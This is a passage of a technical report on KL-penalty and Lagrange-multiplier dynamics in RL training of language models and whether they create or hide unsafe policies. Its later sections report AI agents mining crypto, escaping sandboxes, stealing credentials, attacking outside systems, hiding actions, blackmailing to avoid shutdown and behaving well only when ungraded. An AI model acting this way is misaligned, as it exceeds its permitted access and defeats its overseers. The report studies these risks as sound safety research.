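By the time the policy has used up its KL budget, $\beta$ has fallen to less than a third of its correct value. The policy then overshoots the budget, and $\beta$ climbs for about 95 batches. Accuracy later falls from 79% to 49%. Most of that fall, from 79% to 58%, is the intended effect of the budget. The further fall to 49% and the recovery meet all three tests for a transient collapse, though a mild one.

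The depth of the dip in accuracy depends on how fast the policy responds. If each batch moves the policy ten times as far, $\beta$ falls only to 0.33 and accuracy dips about 2 points below the constrained optimum. The 2% cap therefore limits the dip when the policy learns quickly, but a slow policy can still swing because $\beta$ can drift for dozens of batches before the divergence responds.

### Where the comparison with $\lambda$ fails

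The KL penalty damps swings in its own coefficient because its pull grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The $-\beta\theta$ term in the example represents this pull. A penalty on cost may not have this damping effect. In the two-state task of Moskovitz and colleagues, the best policy jumped from one extreme to the other as $\lambda$ passed 1. Under a KL penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with $\beta$, so an adaptive $\beta$ is less likely to cycle forever.

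The adaptive rule also pushes the KL toward a target rather than only capping it. When a policy stays under a cost limit, $\lambda$ drops to zero and stops there, but $\beta$ keeps shrinking by 2% per batch for as long as a language model stays well under its KL target. After 350 batches, $\beta$ is less than a thousandth of its starting value, and if the model then begins to drift, restoring the penalty takes about 350 more. Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule has the same windup at the lower end.

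A target that is too high can therefore disable the penalty. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used an adaptive coefficient to train models of 70 to 410 million parameters. They report an average target of 6 nats per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that target, a 100-token response could diverge by 600 nats, and each token would on average be about 400 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference. A policy would hardly ever diverge that much. The figure may instead refer to whole responses, in which case 6 nats would be a meaningful limit.

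The biggest difference is that contacts with fragile objects are themselves the harm a designer wants to limit, while KL divergence only stands in for harms such as over-optimisation. The same divergence can be safe in one model and damaging in another, so a controller can hold it exactly on target and still fail to protect the model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models of three sizes without a reference penalty. The models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediately collapsing, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe over-optimisation at similar divergences.

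### How common adaptive $\beta$ is

Recent published work on reasoning mostly does without an adaptive coefficient, and often without a KL penalty at all:

- Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, set $\beta$ to zero when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast code for graphics processors.
- Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, used zero in their main experiments on mathematics.
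- Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, used zero by default for reasoning.
- Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared several fixed values.

Haque and colleagues are the exception. This is only a handful of mostly academic papers, and adaptive coefficients may be more common in commercial training. But the papers suggest that adaptive coefficients are still used mainly in PPO systems that follow the older recipe for training with human feedback.

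There are good reasons to drop the KL penalty in reasoning tasks. A program can check the answers, so the model has less opportunity to exploit errors in a learned reward. Melo and colleagues also point out that the penalty requires keeping a full copy of the base model in memory.

With learned rewards, the penalty gives some protection. Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences using RLOO, which judges each response against the average reward of the others. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the model scored 59.6% before this training, 47.0% after training with the usual KL penalty, and 44.1% after training without it. The penalty prevented only a small part of the loss. Removing it raised the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval, a test of response quality, from 7.3% to 8.2%.

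### Penalties with the wrong gradient

When $\beta$ is fixed, its value cannot oscillate, but the penalty can still destabilise training. Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require adding up every possible response, so training systems estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues studied two common estimators. With $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ as the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a token, they are

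$$K_1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho .$$

Both give the right divergence on average, but $K_3$ is less noisy. The trouble comes from their gradients.

Changing the policy affects the average penalty by changing both which responses the model samples and the penalty on each response. A system that subtracts the estimate from the *reward* accounts only for the change in sampling, because it treats the penalty as a fixed score and makes heavily penalised responses less likely. If the system instead adds the estimate to the *loss*, it differentiates the formula for responses it has already sampled, so it accounts only for the change in each response's penalty.

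For $K_1$, the second effect averages to zero. The reference model does not change during training, so the gradient of $K_1$ is the gradient of $\ln \pi$, which averages to zero because probabilities add up to 1. Putting $K_1$ in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient on average, but putting it in the loss does not, on average, pull the model towards the reference model.

Suppose the model in the example gives the correct answer half the time. With $K_1$ in the loss, a sampled correct answer pushes the log-odds down by $0.5\beta$ and a sampled wrong answer pushes them up by $0.5\beta$. Neither push depends on the reference model's probability of 0.1. The reward's average push is 0.25, so at $\beta = 1$ each sample adds noise twice as large as the signal. Raising $\beta$ increases the noise without restraining the model.

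Using $K_3$ in the reward can be worse, because it can push the policy away from the reference model. In the example, when the model is correct 90% of the time, a correct answer has a penalty of 1.3 and a wrong answer has a penalty of 5.8. The reference model favours wrong answers, but the penalty makes the trained model avoid them even more. This reversal begins at about 73% accuracy. Below that, the penalty pushes the policy toward the reference model, but too weakly to balance the reward even at $\beta = 1$.

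The table gives the accuracy at which the example's average gradient becomes zero, alongside Shah and colleagues' results from training real models.

| Estimator and place | Example at $\beta = 0.4$ | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | 58% | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | approaches 100%, as without a penalty | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| $K_3$ in the reward | approaches 100% | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
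| $K_3$ in the loss | 66% | Stable |

An accuracy near 100% does no harm in the example because the reward is exact. But it also means nothing restrains the policy, which becomes dangerous when noise or a faulty reward pushes it in a bad direction.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With $K_1$ in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every value except 0.1. Because it was unstable at 0.05 but stable at 0.1, noise is a more plausible cause than excess restraint. Qwen tolerated the noise better, although the paper is inconsistent about whether it was stable at 0.1.

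GRPO, the usual algorithm for reasoning, puts $K_3$ in the loss. The gradient of $K_3$ is also wrong, but it still pulls towards the reference model, though not as strongly or weakly as the correct penalty would. At $\beta$ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the example settles at 82%, 66% and 40%, while the correct gradient gives 94%, 58% and 28%. A designer who copies a coefficient from one system to another may therefore change the constraint pressure without noticing.

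Training with the correct gradient produced better final models. At $\beta = 0.05$, putting $K_1$ in the reward instead of $K_3$ in the loss improved Qwen's scores by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions. For Llama, the improvements were 16% and 4%. At $\beta = 0.1$, putting $K_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat putting it in the loss alone.

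In both stable set-ups, a larger $\beta$ reduced performance, which fits the closed-form example. However, this reduction was lasting rather than a temporary collapse.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from responses produced by its earlier versions, which saves time but makes the data out of date. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles using data up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with $\beta = 0.005$ and either $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss. This suggests that too little pressure can cause a collapse, just as too much can.

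### Large gradients and slow learning

Even a correct KL gradient can be very large. Melo and colleagues write the gradient as an average over sampled tokens of

$$\nabla \ln \pi \,\left(\ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + 1\right) .$$

As the reference model's probability for a token approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, but slowly. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5, the bracket is about 14 when the reference model gives it one in a million, and about 28 when the reference model gives it one in a trillion. Factors of this size hardly matter at $\beta = 0.001$, but at $\beta = 1$ a few such tokens could dominate an update.

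Melo and colleagues tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics. They made training aggressive, with a learning rate five times the usual one and batches a twelfth of the usual size. With GRPO, the model's accuracy collapsed to well below its level before this training. Only the strongest penalty, $\beta = 1$, helped to prevent the collapse, but it also reduced performance. The largest gradients also grew under the penalty. Clipping shortens such gradients but leaves their direction unchanged, so a few unusual tokens can still steer the update.

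GRPO also collapsed without a KL penalty, so unbounded KL gradients cannot be the original cause. In this experiment, the penalty was a poor way to control updates that were too large. Predicting which tokens would change the policy too abruptly and leaving them out worked better. This removed fewer than 8% of tokens and kept training stable under the same aggressive settings.

Baronio and colleagues had a similar experience with *Kevin*, a model that started to produce repetitive nonsense after long training. An early sign was the opening of its reasoning, which had always been "Okay," but changed to variants such as "Okay Amigos". These variants became more common from about step 48, and the nonsense began about 15 steps later.

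The researchers tried KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, but neither made the model more stable. In the plotted comparison, reward levelled off with $\beta = 0.001$ but kept rising with $\beta = 0$. Clipping gradients much more tightly and changing how the loss accounts for response length worked better, together delaying nonsensical output until step 100.

Excess pressure could explain the plateau, but the KL coefficient was only 0.001. Even a response that had diverged by 100 nats would lose only 0.1, while a correct program earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation. Noise from the KL term could also have slowed learning, as Shah and colleagues' results suggest. Whatever the cause, reward stopped rising instead of dropping and recovering, so the plateau fails two of the tests for a transient collapse.

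### An entropy bonus in place of the penalty

Some designers would like to drop the reference model and reward randomness instead. Çağatan and Akgün compared the two options by training Pythia models to summarise online posts. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for responses to which the model itself gave low probability, scaled by response length so that length alone would not increase the bonus.

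At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three model sizes quickly over-optimised the reward, whatever the size of the entropy bonus. Training with a KL penalty remained stable at the same rate. With the entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at a twentieth of that rate, and it never did better than before reinforcement learning. The smallest model trained well at a tenth of that rate, but it did equally well with the bonus set to zero.

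Çağatan and Akgün explain this by saying that the entropy bonus lacks a restoring force. When a policy drifts, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back to the reference model. The entropy bonus can also grow as the policy drifts, which rewards the drift. For responses of a fixed length, an entropy bonus is mathematically equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible string of tokens the same probability, so it pulls the policy towards random text.

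The researchers also reversed the sign, rewarding the model for being *less* random. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model, even at the higher learning rate, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Tightening PPO's clipping range to 0.0001 did not help the larger model either. The contrast with the KL penalty is strong, but the researchers ran each setting only once, and chance could partly explain the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable.

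These runs suffered from too little restraint, so their failure is over-optimisation and not a transient collapse.

### Resetting the reference model

Even with a fixed $\beta$, the pressure can change suddenly if the designer replaces the reference model. NVIDIA researchers replaced it repeatedly in *ProRL* (2025) and *Scaling Up RL* to keep the KL term from dominating the objective.

In the example, a policy trained to the optimum at $\beta = 0.4$ is correct 58% of the time. It stops improving there because the pull from the penalty cancels the push from the reward. If the designer makes this policy the new reference, the pull disappears at once. The policy's rate of improvement jumps from zero to its maximum of 0.05 per batch, and the pull builds up again as the policy moves away from the new reference.

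The new optimum is 94% correct, the same accuracy that the original reference would allow at $\beta = 0.2$. A second reset raises accuracy to 99.5%, the same as dividing the original coefficient by three. Each reset therefore has the same effect as permanently lowering the coefficient, even though $\beta$ never changes.

Resets also change what the KL measures. At 94% correct, the policy is 0.35 nats from its new reference but 1.96 nats from the original model. Measuring the total change requires keeping the first reference model and comparing against it.

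Releasing the pressure raises accuracy when the reward is exact, as in the example, but if the reward is faulty, the policy can exploit its faults further. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between asynchronous training with and without a KL penalty, which suggests that a reference close to the current policy is often enough to keep training stable.

Resets work badly with an adaptive coefficient. A reset sets the measured divergence to zero, which is below the controller's target, so the controller lowers $\beta$ by up to 2% per batch. This weakens the penalty just after the reset has removed its pull. In the example, the combination would restart the cycle that began at batch 0. A designer could avoid this by holding $\beta$ constant until the divergence has built up again.

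### Controlling entropy with feedback

Feedback control has also reached the problem of falling entropy, where a model's answers become too similar for it to keep learning. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, keep entropy at a chosen level with a proportional-integral controller. They define a correction

$$\alpha_t = K_P\,(H_t - H_{\text{target}}) + K_I \sum_{k<t} (H_k - H_{\text{target}}),$$

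where $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$. The correction changes how much the model learns from different samples. Successful samples get a weight of $1+\alpha$ and unsuccessful ones a weight of $1-\alpha$. Learning from successes makes the model repeat what it already does, which lowers entropy, while learning from failures spreads probability over alternatives, which raises it. The method reweights only tokens to which the model gives a probability above 95%, since these affect entropy most.

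The researchers used $K_P = 1$, $K_I = 0.01$ and a target of 0.1. If entropy drops to 0.02, the proportional term immediately sets $\alpha$ to −0.08, while the integral term takes 100 steps at that entropy to contribute another −0.08. By then, successes count for 0.84 and failures for 1.16. Ziegler and colleagues' rule for $\beta$ has no proportional term, so its only damping comes from the pull of the KL penalty.

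Yang and colleagues prove that proportional control alone brings entropy to its target when the model learns only from its own current responses (on-policy training). When the model learns from slightly older responses (off-policy training), proportional control leaves a lasting error that the integral term is needed to remove.

They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

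| Method | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, without entropy control | 55.2% | 49.3% |
| Proportional control | – | 52.2% |
| Proportional-integral control | 58.7% | 54.7% |

In the on-policy runs, the entropy of ordinary GRPO dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps, and its performance then declined. With the controller, entropy stayed near the target and accuracy kept improving. An older method that prevented entropy from collapsing, but did not hold it at the target, reached 56.9%. Preventing the collapse may therefore account for about half of the gain over GRPO, and holding entropy at the target for the other half.

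These results show that feedback can hold a training statistic steady in a large model without reducing capability. They provide less evidence about damping, because the main comparisons do not include a controller with only an integral term. The designer must also choose the target by hand, and even a controller that holds entropy perfectly at its target would produce a poor model if the target were wrong.

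### Telling oscillation from other failures

If $\beta$ is constant, oscillation in $\beta$ cannot cause a failure. This rules out feedback through $\beta$ as the cause of Shah and colleagues' collapses, the nonsense that *Kevin* produced, and the over-optimisation under an entropy bonus. The same applies to the GRPO failure that Çağatan and colleagues studied, because they trained models with no KL penalty. They varied how often training reused each batch of responses. GRPO typically became unstable at around 8 uses per batch and had collapsed in most set-ups by 16.

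The likely cause there is PPO-style clipping. Once a token's probability has changed by more than the permitted amount, clipping removes the incentive to change it further but does not pull it back. Çağatan and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty on the squared change, which pulls the policy back continuously. Training then remained stable for more reuses of each batch, with similar accuracy. This pull explains the difference, as it did with the KL penalty.

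Haque and colleagues used an adaptive coefficient, so their study is the best place to look for oscillation. They describe PPO as a feedback loop between reward, KL divergence and the change in token probabilities, and treat three failures as instabilities of that loop. Two of the failures are easier to explain as software or numerical faults. In one, a library marked the trainable parameters as frozen, so the model never changed. In the other, 16-bit arithmetic was so imprecise that calculated probability ratios exceeded a million in the first steps of training.

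The coefficient $\beta$ can be misleading on its own. A frozen model's divergence stays at zero, so an adaptive rule would keep lowering $\beta$. Someone who saw only a log of $\beta$ would likely conclude that the penalty was too strong, when the model was not training at all.

In the third failure, extreme rewards led the model to produce incoherent text. This is closer to a real instability of the loop, since the KL penalty on such text can be very large. But the remedies were to limit extreme rewards, skip batches in which probabilities had changed more than fivefold, and restore earlier parameters after numerical errors. None of these changes how $\beta$ responds to the divergence, so the failure is weak evidence of an oscillating coefficient.

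A more direct test would be to restart a swinging run from a checkpoint with $\beta$ held at its recent average. If the controller caused the swings, they should die out, because a fixed KL penalty damps them on its own. If a faulty gradient caused them, they should continue, and with $K_1$ in the loss they should grow if the designer raises $\beta$.

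## Can an episode create an unsafe policy?

An oscillating multiplier can produce an unsafe policy, most often before or after a collapse, when the penalty is too weak for what the policy can do. At the lowest point of a collapse, the policy usually does too little to cause much harm. Whether a weakly restrained policy hurts anyone depends on how people use it.

### Three meanings of "unsafe"

In research on constrained training, an unsafe policy is usually one whose average cost exceeds the limit. If the robot in the room of fragile objects averages 30 contacts per episode under a limit of 25, its policy is unsafe in this sense, even if the room is only simulated.

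"Unsafe" can also mean that a policy would cause harm if someone deployed it. A policy may be harmful in this sense even when it stays under its limit, because the limit applies only to the average of whatever the cost measures. In Safe RLHF, for example, cautious responses can offset harmful ones. If the limit was set cautiously, a policy slightly over it may still be harmless in use.

A policy can also cause harm during training, because reinforcement learning works by letting it act. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a product. The arm could damage itself or the factory, or injure people nearby, and a safe final policy would not undo the damage. A language model that runs code on real computers during training poses the same problem.

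The evidence rarely covers more than one of these meanings. Robot benchmarks measure costs against a limit in simulation, while AI companies describe harmful actions, usually without a numerical limit.

### When the penalty is too weak

One risky phase comes before $\lambda$ has grown. *Enhance the Safety* describes sharp spikes in cost early in training, even when the policy can eventually meet its limit. The danger depends on what the policy can already do. A robot with random initial parameters may bump into things but can't do much on purpose, while a policy that has finished training without a constraint is fully capable and still unrestrained. Language models are closer to the second case, since they can often write code and use tools before reinforcement learning begins.

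The policy can also become unsafe after the trough. In the worked example with $K_I = 4$, $x$ falls below its limit at $t \approx 0.94$ and climbs back to it at about 2.56. By then $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.89, less than half its correct value of 2. This is too little pressure to hold $x$ at the limit, so $x$ rises to 1.39 and stays over the limit until about 4.19. A policy tested at any time between 0.94 and 2.56 would comply, but further training would soon push it over the limit.

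This rebound is only a fifth as large as the original violation, and later ones are smaller still. But a real policy keeps learning, so it may come out of a trough with new skills.

New skills can cause a violation even without a trough. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but limited the time it could spend outside a safe zone narrower than the circle. With an ordinary multiplier, the robot roughly kept to its limit until around iteration 350, largely because it could not yet run. Once it learned to run, its time outside the zone spiked because the correct multiplier rose faster than the actual one could follow.

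The worked example shows the same effect. Suppose training has settled at $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, and the robot then learns something that raises its best unconstrained speed from 3 to 5. The correct multiplier jumps to 4, and $x$ exceeds the limit while $\lambda$ rises toward 4.

| Multiplier rule | Highest $x$ after the new skill |
|---|---|
| Integral only, $K_I = 0.25$ | 2.47 |
| Integral only, $K_I = 4$ | 1.71 |
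| $K_I = 4$ with $K_P = 3$, setting $\lambda$ directly | 1.37 |

The slow multiplier, which avoided overshoot when the constraint first applied, now allows the largest violation. Starting $\lambda$ high is not a reliable solution either. In Achiam and colleagues' tests with a simple point robot, an initial multiplier of 1,000 ensured compliance but could greatly reduce return. They also point out that $\lambda$ may already have fallen by the time the robot learns something dangerous.

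### Why the trough itself is usually harmless

At its lowest point in the worked example, $x$ is 0.11, so the robot hardly moves. A fixed penalty had a similar effect on the four-legged robot, which never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5, though with a coefficient of 1 it incurred very high constraint costs. An overcautious language model refuses harmless requests, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous. These examples give good reason to think that most temporary collapses are more a performance problem than a safety problem.

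However, doing nothing is sometimes harmful, as when a drone that should provide network coverage sits on its charger. A policy with several constraints can also guard too much against one hazard and too little against another. This can happen when training normalises the sum of reward and costs, as in the earlier GRPO example, because raising one constraint's multiplier then weakens the other constraints.

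A model can also temporarily lose safe behaviour, as networks lost their skill on earlier tasks in the stability-gap experiments. If an earlier stage of training taught a language model to refuse dangerous requests, a sudden change in pressure on something else might weaken those refusals for a while. This is an inference, since those experiments tested image recognition and simple control tasks.

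### Keeping every update near the limit

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep policies near the limit throughout training. At each update, CPO uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[A_R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta ,$$

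where $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the reward and cost advantages of the new policy's actions. The last condition defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be reliable.

Solving this problem still involves a multiplier, but CPO calculates a new one for every update and stores nothing in between, so past violations can't cause windup. In the worked example, with exact measurements, CPO would move $x$ from 3 to 1 in steps of the permitted size and hold it there, even when the best unconstrained speed rose to 5.

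Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one exact update can exceed the cost limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The bound is loose when distant costs count heavily. With the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Even with $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, the new policy could exceed its limit by 14 units of discounted cost without contradicting the theorem.

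The practical algorithm only approximates this update. It estimates everything from samples and treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy. If no permitted change would meet the limit, it takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward. Such a step could briefly reduce capability, although the algorithm goes back to optimising reward as soon as an acceptable change exists. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost, using a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. This almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

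In experiments, CPO took the cost almost directly to its limit on every task, while the ordinary multiplier often corrected too much or too little. Both methods used the same trust-region updates, so the difference probably came from how each one set its multiplier.

Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a Safety Gym study in which simple multiplier methods matched or outperformed it. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested CPO on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Over the last 100 epochs (training rounds of 20,000 steps each), CPO exceeded the limit on at least four tasks, with an average cost of 33.3 in the worst case.

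Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, developed a successor called C-TRPO, which measures distance between policies differently so that the trust region contains only safe ones. In theory, this guarantees compliance throughout training. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, C-TRPO ended over the limit on three of the nine tasks, with an average cost of up to 34.8. A likely reason is that C-TRPO, like CPO, has to estimate costs from a limited sample.

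Belouadah and colleagues' own method, CSPO, keeps a stored multiplier but adds an immediate penalty while the policy is over its limit. With $g$ as the violation, the total pressure is roughly

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2} ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Dividing by the squared length of the cost gradient makes the extra push gentler where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost. The extra penalty disappears once the policy complies, so it leaves no surplus behind.

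CSPO's final average cost was under the limit on all nine tasks. After a violation, it took an average of 2 to 8 epochs to comply again, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 26 for PPO with an ordinary multiplier. With the ordinary multiplier, return after these recoveries was within about 2% of its earlier level on six tasks, but 15% to 19% lower on the other three. Corrections can therefore greatly reduce capability on some tasks, although the comparison does not show whether return later recovered. The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for walking and navigation tasks, which may have given CSPO an advantage.

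### How a bad intermediate policy could cause harm

A policy that breaks its limit inside a simulator harms no one if training soon overwrites it. For harm to follow, at least one of these things has to happen:

- The policy acts on real equipment or computer systems during training or testing.
- Someone saves it as a checkpoint and later selects that checkpoint for release.
- Staff use it for their own work before training ends.
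- It generates data that trains another model, or it becomes the reference model for a KL penalty.

Choosing a checkpoint by its return can select an unsafe policy. $J^*$ is the highest return possible within the limit, so any checkpoint whose true return is above $J^*$ must exceed the limit. In the worked example, the loss after the trough is lowest at $t = 3.24$, the peak of the rebound. A designer who saved checkpoints after the trough and chose the one with the highest return would pick the one that exceeds the limit the most.

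An episode could also lead to unsafe policies through the reference model, which is easy to overlook. If the policy was unsafe during a rebound and a reset like those in NVIDIA's runs made it the new reference model, the KL penalty would pull later policies towards it.

### Incidents in language-model training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the clearest case of harm during training, which involved a language-model agent called ROME. During reinforcement learning, ROME tried to reach internal network resources and used some of its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall. The researchers first learned of this from security alerts. They found that the behaviour arose "without any explicit instruction", according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started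 secretly mining crypto* (2026).

ROME's mining caused actual harm by taking computing power away from training and raising costs. But the researchers link its behaviour to reinforcement learning in general, not to a change in constraint pressure.

The best evidence that intermediate models can be worse than final ones comes from Anthropic's testing of its Claude Mythos Preview model. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* describes reckless actions on difficult tasks and reports that, in rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved" but did not consider the problems completely gone.

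These reports don't give incident rates, so earlier versions might account for more incidents partly because staff used them more or tested them in riskier settings. The improvement could also have come from additional safety training, which would change the objective, whereas a policy recovering as its multiplier settles would have the same objective throughout. Still, intermediate versions can matter outside the training run. The system card reports that Anthropic's staff used the model widely in their own work, often with more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models.

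*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case involving Claude 4, the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment found several problems, including harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. A 2025 Anthropic case study found that models from across the industry sometimes took such actions, for example blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, so the problem was not specific to unfinished models.

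An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real computer systems in January 2026. According to Anthropic's assessment of this and three similar incidents, the models were taking part in security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The checkpoint attacked outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

This incident shows that a checkpoint with access to real systems can do harm before release. It does not show that early checkpoints are worse, because two of the other incidents involved the production models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the checkpoint's behaviour was no more severe than theirs. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access and found no further cases as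 serious as these four.

Training can also make a model less safe than it was at an earlier checkpoint. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack in their simulated security tests. After training, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It behaved well in tests with no obvious grader.

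Here the model became more dangerous because training rewarded cheating, and the final version was the unsafe one. Lowering a penalty weight after a trough would not necessarily have this effect. But if cheating raises the cost as well as the reward, a low $\lambda$ would penalize it less, so the model could learn to cheat during a rebound.

Anthropic has treated training itself as a source of risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, then resumed most of it with additional monitoring. Some high-risk training environments remained paused until people could review them.

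### The missing causal link

Neither the robot experiments nor the language-model incidents connect a swinging multiplier to harm outside a simulator. Achiam and colleagues' running robot comes closest. Its multiplier lagged behind a new skill and its cost spiked, whereas CPO kept the cost near the limit on the same task. But the spike did not follow a temporary collapse, and the boundary the robot crossed was a simulated line with no wall.

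The language-model incidents show that intermediate policies can act on real systems and that people use them before training ends, but not that a change in a multiplier or a KL coefficient caused the unsafe behaviour. To test this, researchers would have to save policies throughout a cycle of $\lambda$, run them in an isolated copy of a realistic environment, and compare their harmful actions with those from a run with $\lambda$ fixed.

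## Can an episode hide an unsafe policy?

A temporary collapse can hide an unsafe policy from evaluators, because a policy that has lost ability, or is under unusually strong pressure, does less harm in tests than it may do later. Evaluators may also miss violations by testing at the wrong times, or miss dangerous responses by relying on an average cost. Experiments support most of these points separately, but few of those experiments involve a multiplier.

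### Test timing

In the worked example with $K_I = 4$, $x$ completes a cycle every 3.24 units of time. Tests spaced at that interval always measure the run at the same point in its cycle.

| Test schedule | First three readings of $x$ | What the readings suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3.24, from $t = 0$ | 3.00, 1.39, 1.08 | A steady approach to the limit from above |
| Every 3.24, from $t = 1.62$ | 0.11, 0.82, 0.97 | A cautious policy that never breaks the limit |
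| Every 1.62, from $t = 0.94$ | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | A policy that has already settled |

The first schedule misses the trough, so evaluators would not learn that the policy had almost stopped moving. The second misses the rebound to 1.39. Under the third, evaluators test twice as often but miss every swing, because each test falls exactly when $x$ crosses the limit.

Three evenly spaced tests per cycle are much safer. If the swings stay the same size, at least one test will show half or more of the peak violation, and another will show half or more of the deepest overshoot. But evaluators rarely know the cycle length in advance, and it can vary a lot between runs.

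An experiment on forgetting shows how much the timing of a temporary loss can vary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on one set of invented biographies and then on another. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned although the model never saw those facts again, and later declined slowly. Changing the learning rate and batch size changed the number of training steps before the lowest point by a factor of three, but that point always came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. Scheduling tests by learning progress rather than by step count would therefore have caught the low point more reliably. The experiment had no multiplier, so it supports the point about timing only by analogy.

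Many of the constrained-training experiments described earlier report results only from the end of training or the end of a training round, so they would miss a dip no matter how long its cycle was. Some developers test earlier, as Anthropic did with Claude 4.

### Lost ability that looks like safety

How often a model causes harm in a test depends on how often it attempts the harmful task and how often its attempts succeed. Suppose a model attempts a harmful task half the time and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, so it causes harm in 45% of tests. If a temporary collapse in capability cuts its success rate to 30%, measured harm falls to 15%, even though the model still attempts the task half the time.

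Measured harm can even fall while the model becomes more willing:

| Stage | Attempts | Success when trying | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| In the trough, same willingness | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| In the trough, more willing | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| After recovery, still more willing | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The true change in risk appears when ability returns, so an evaluator who compared only the first and third rows would wrongly conclude that training had nearly halved the risk.

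A high multiplier can also make the model attempt harmful tasks less often. If attempts fell from 50% to 5% while the success rate stayed at 90%, measured harm would be 4.5%, and the model really would be safer at that moment. But if the refusals depend on excess pressure, some of the improvement will disappear as $\lambda$ falls. To predict what happens next, evaluators need to know whether the attempt rate or the success rate changed, and why.

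### How quickly suppressed ability returns

The best measurements of hidden ability come from machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model in reverse on scientific abstracts and computer code to worsen its predictions of them. After 100 rounds, its accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to zero. They then trained it briefly on three kinds of data, in amounts measured against the size of the removed set.

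| Amount of new training data | Removed material | Similar material | Unrelated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
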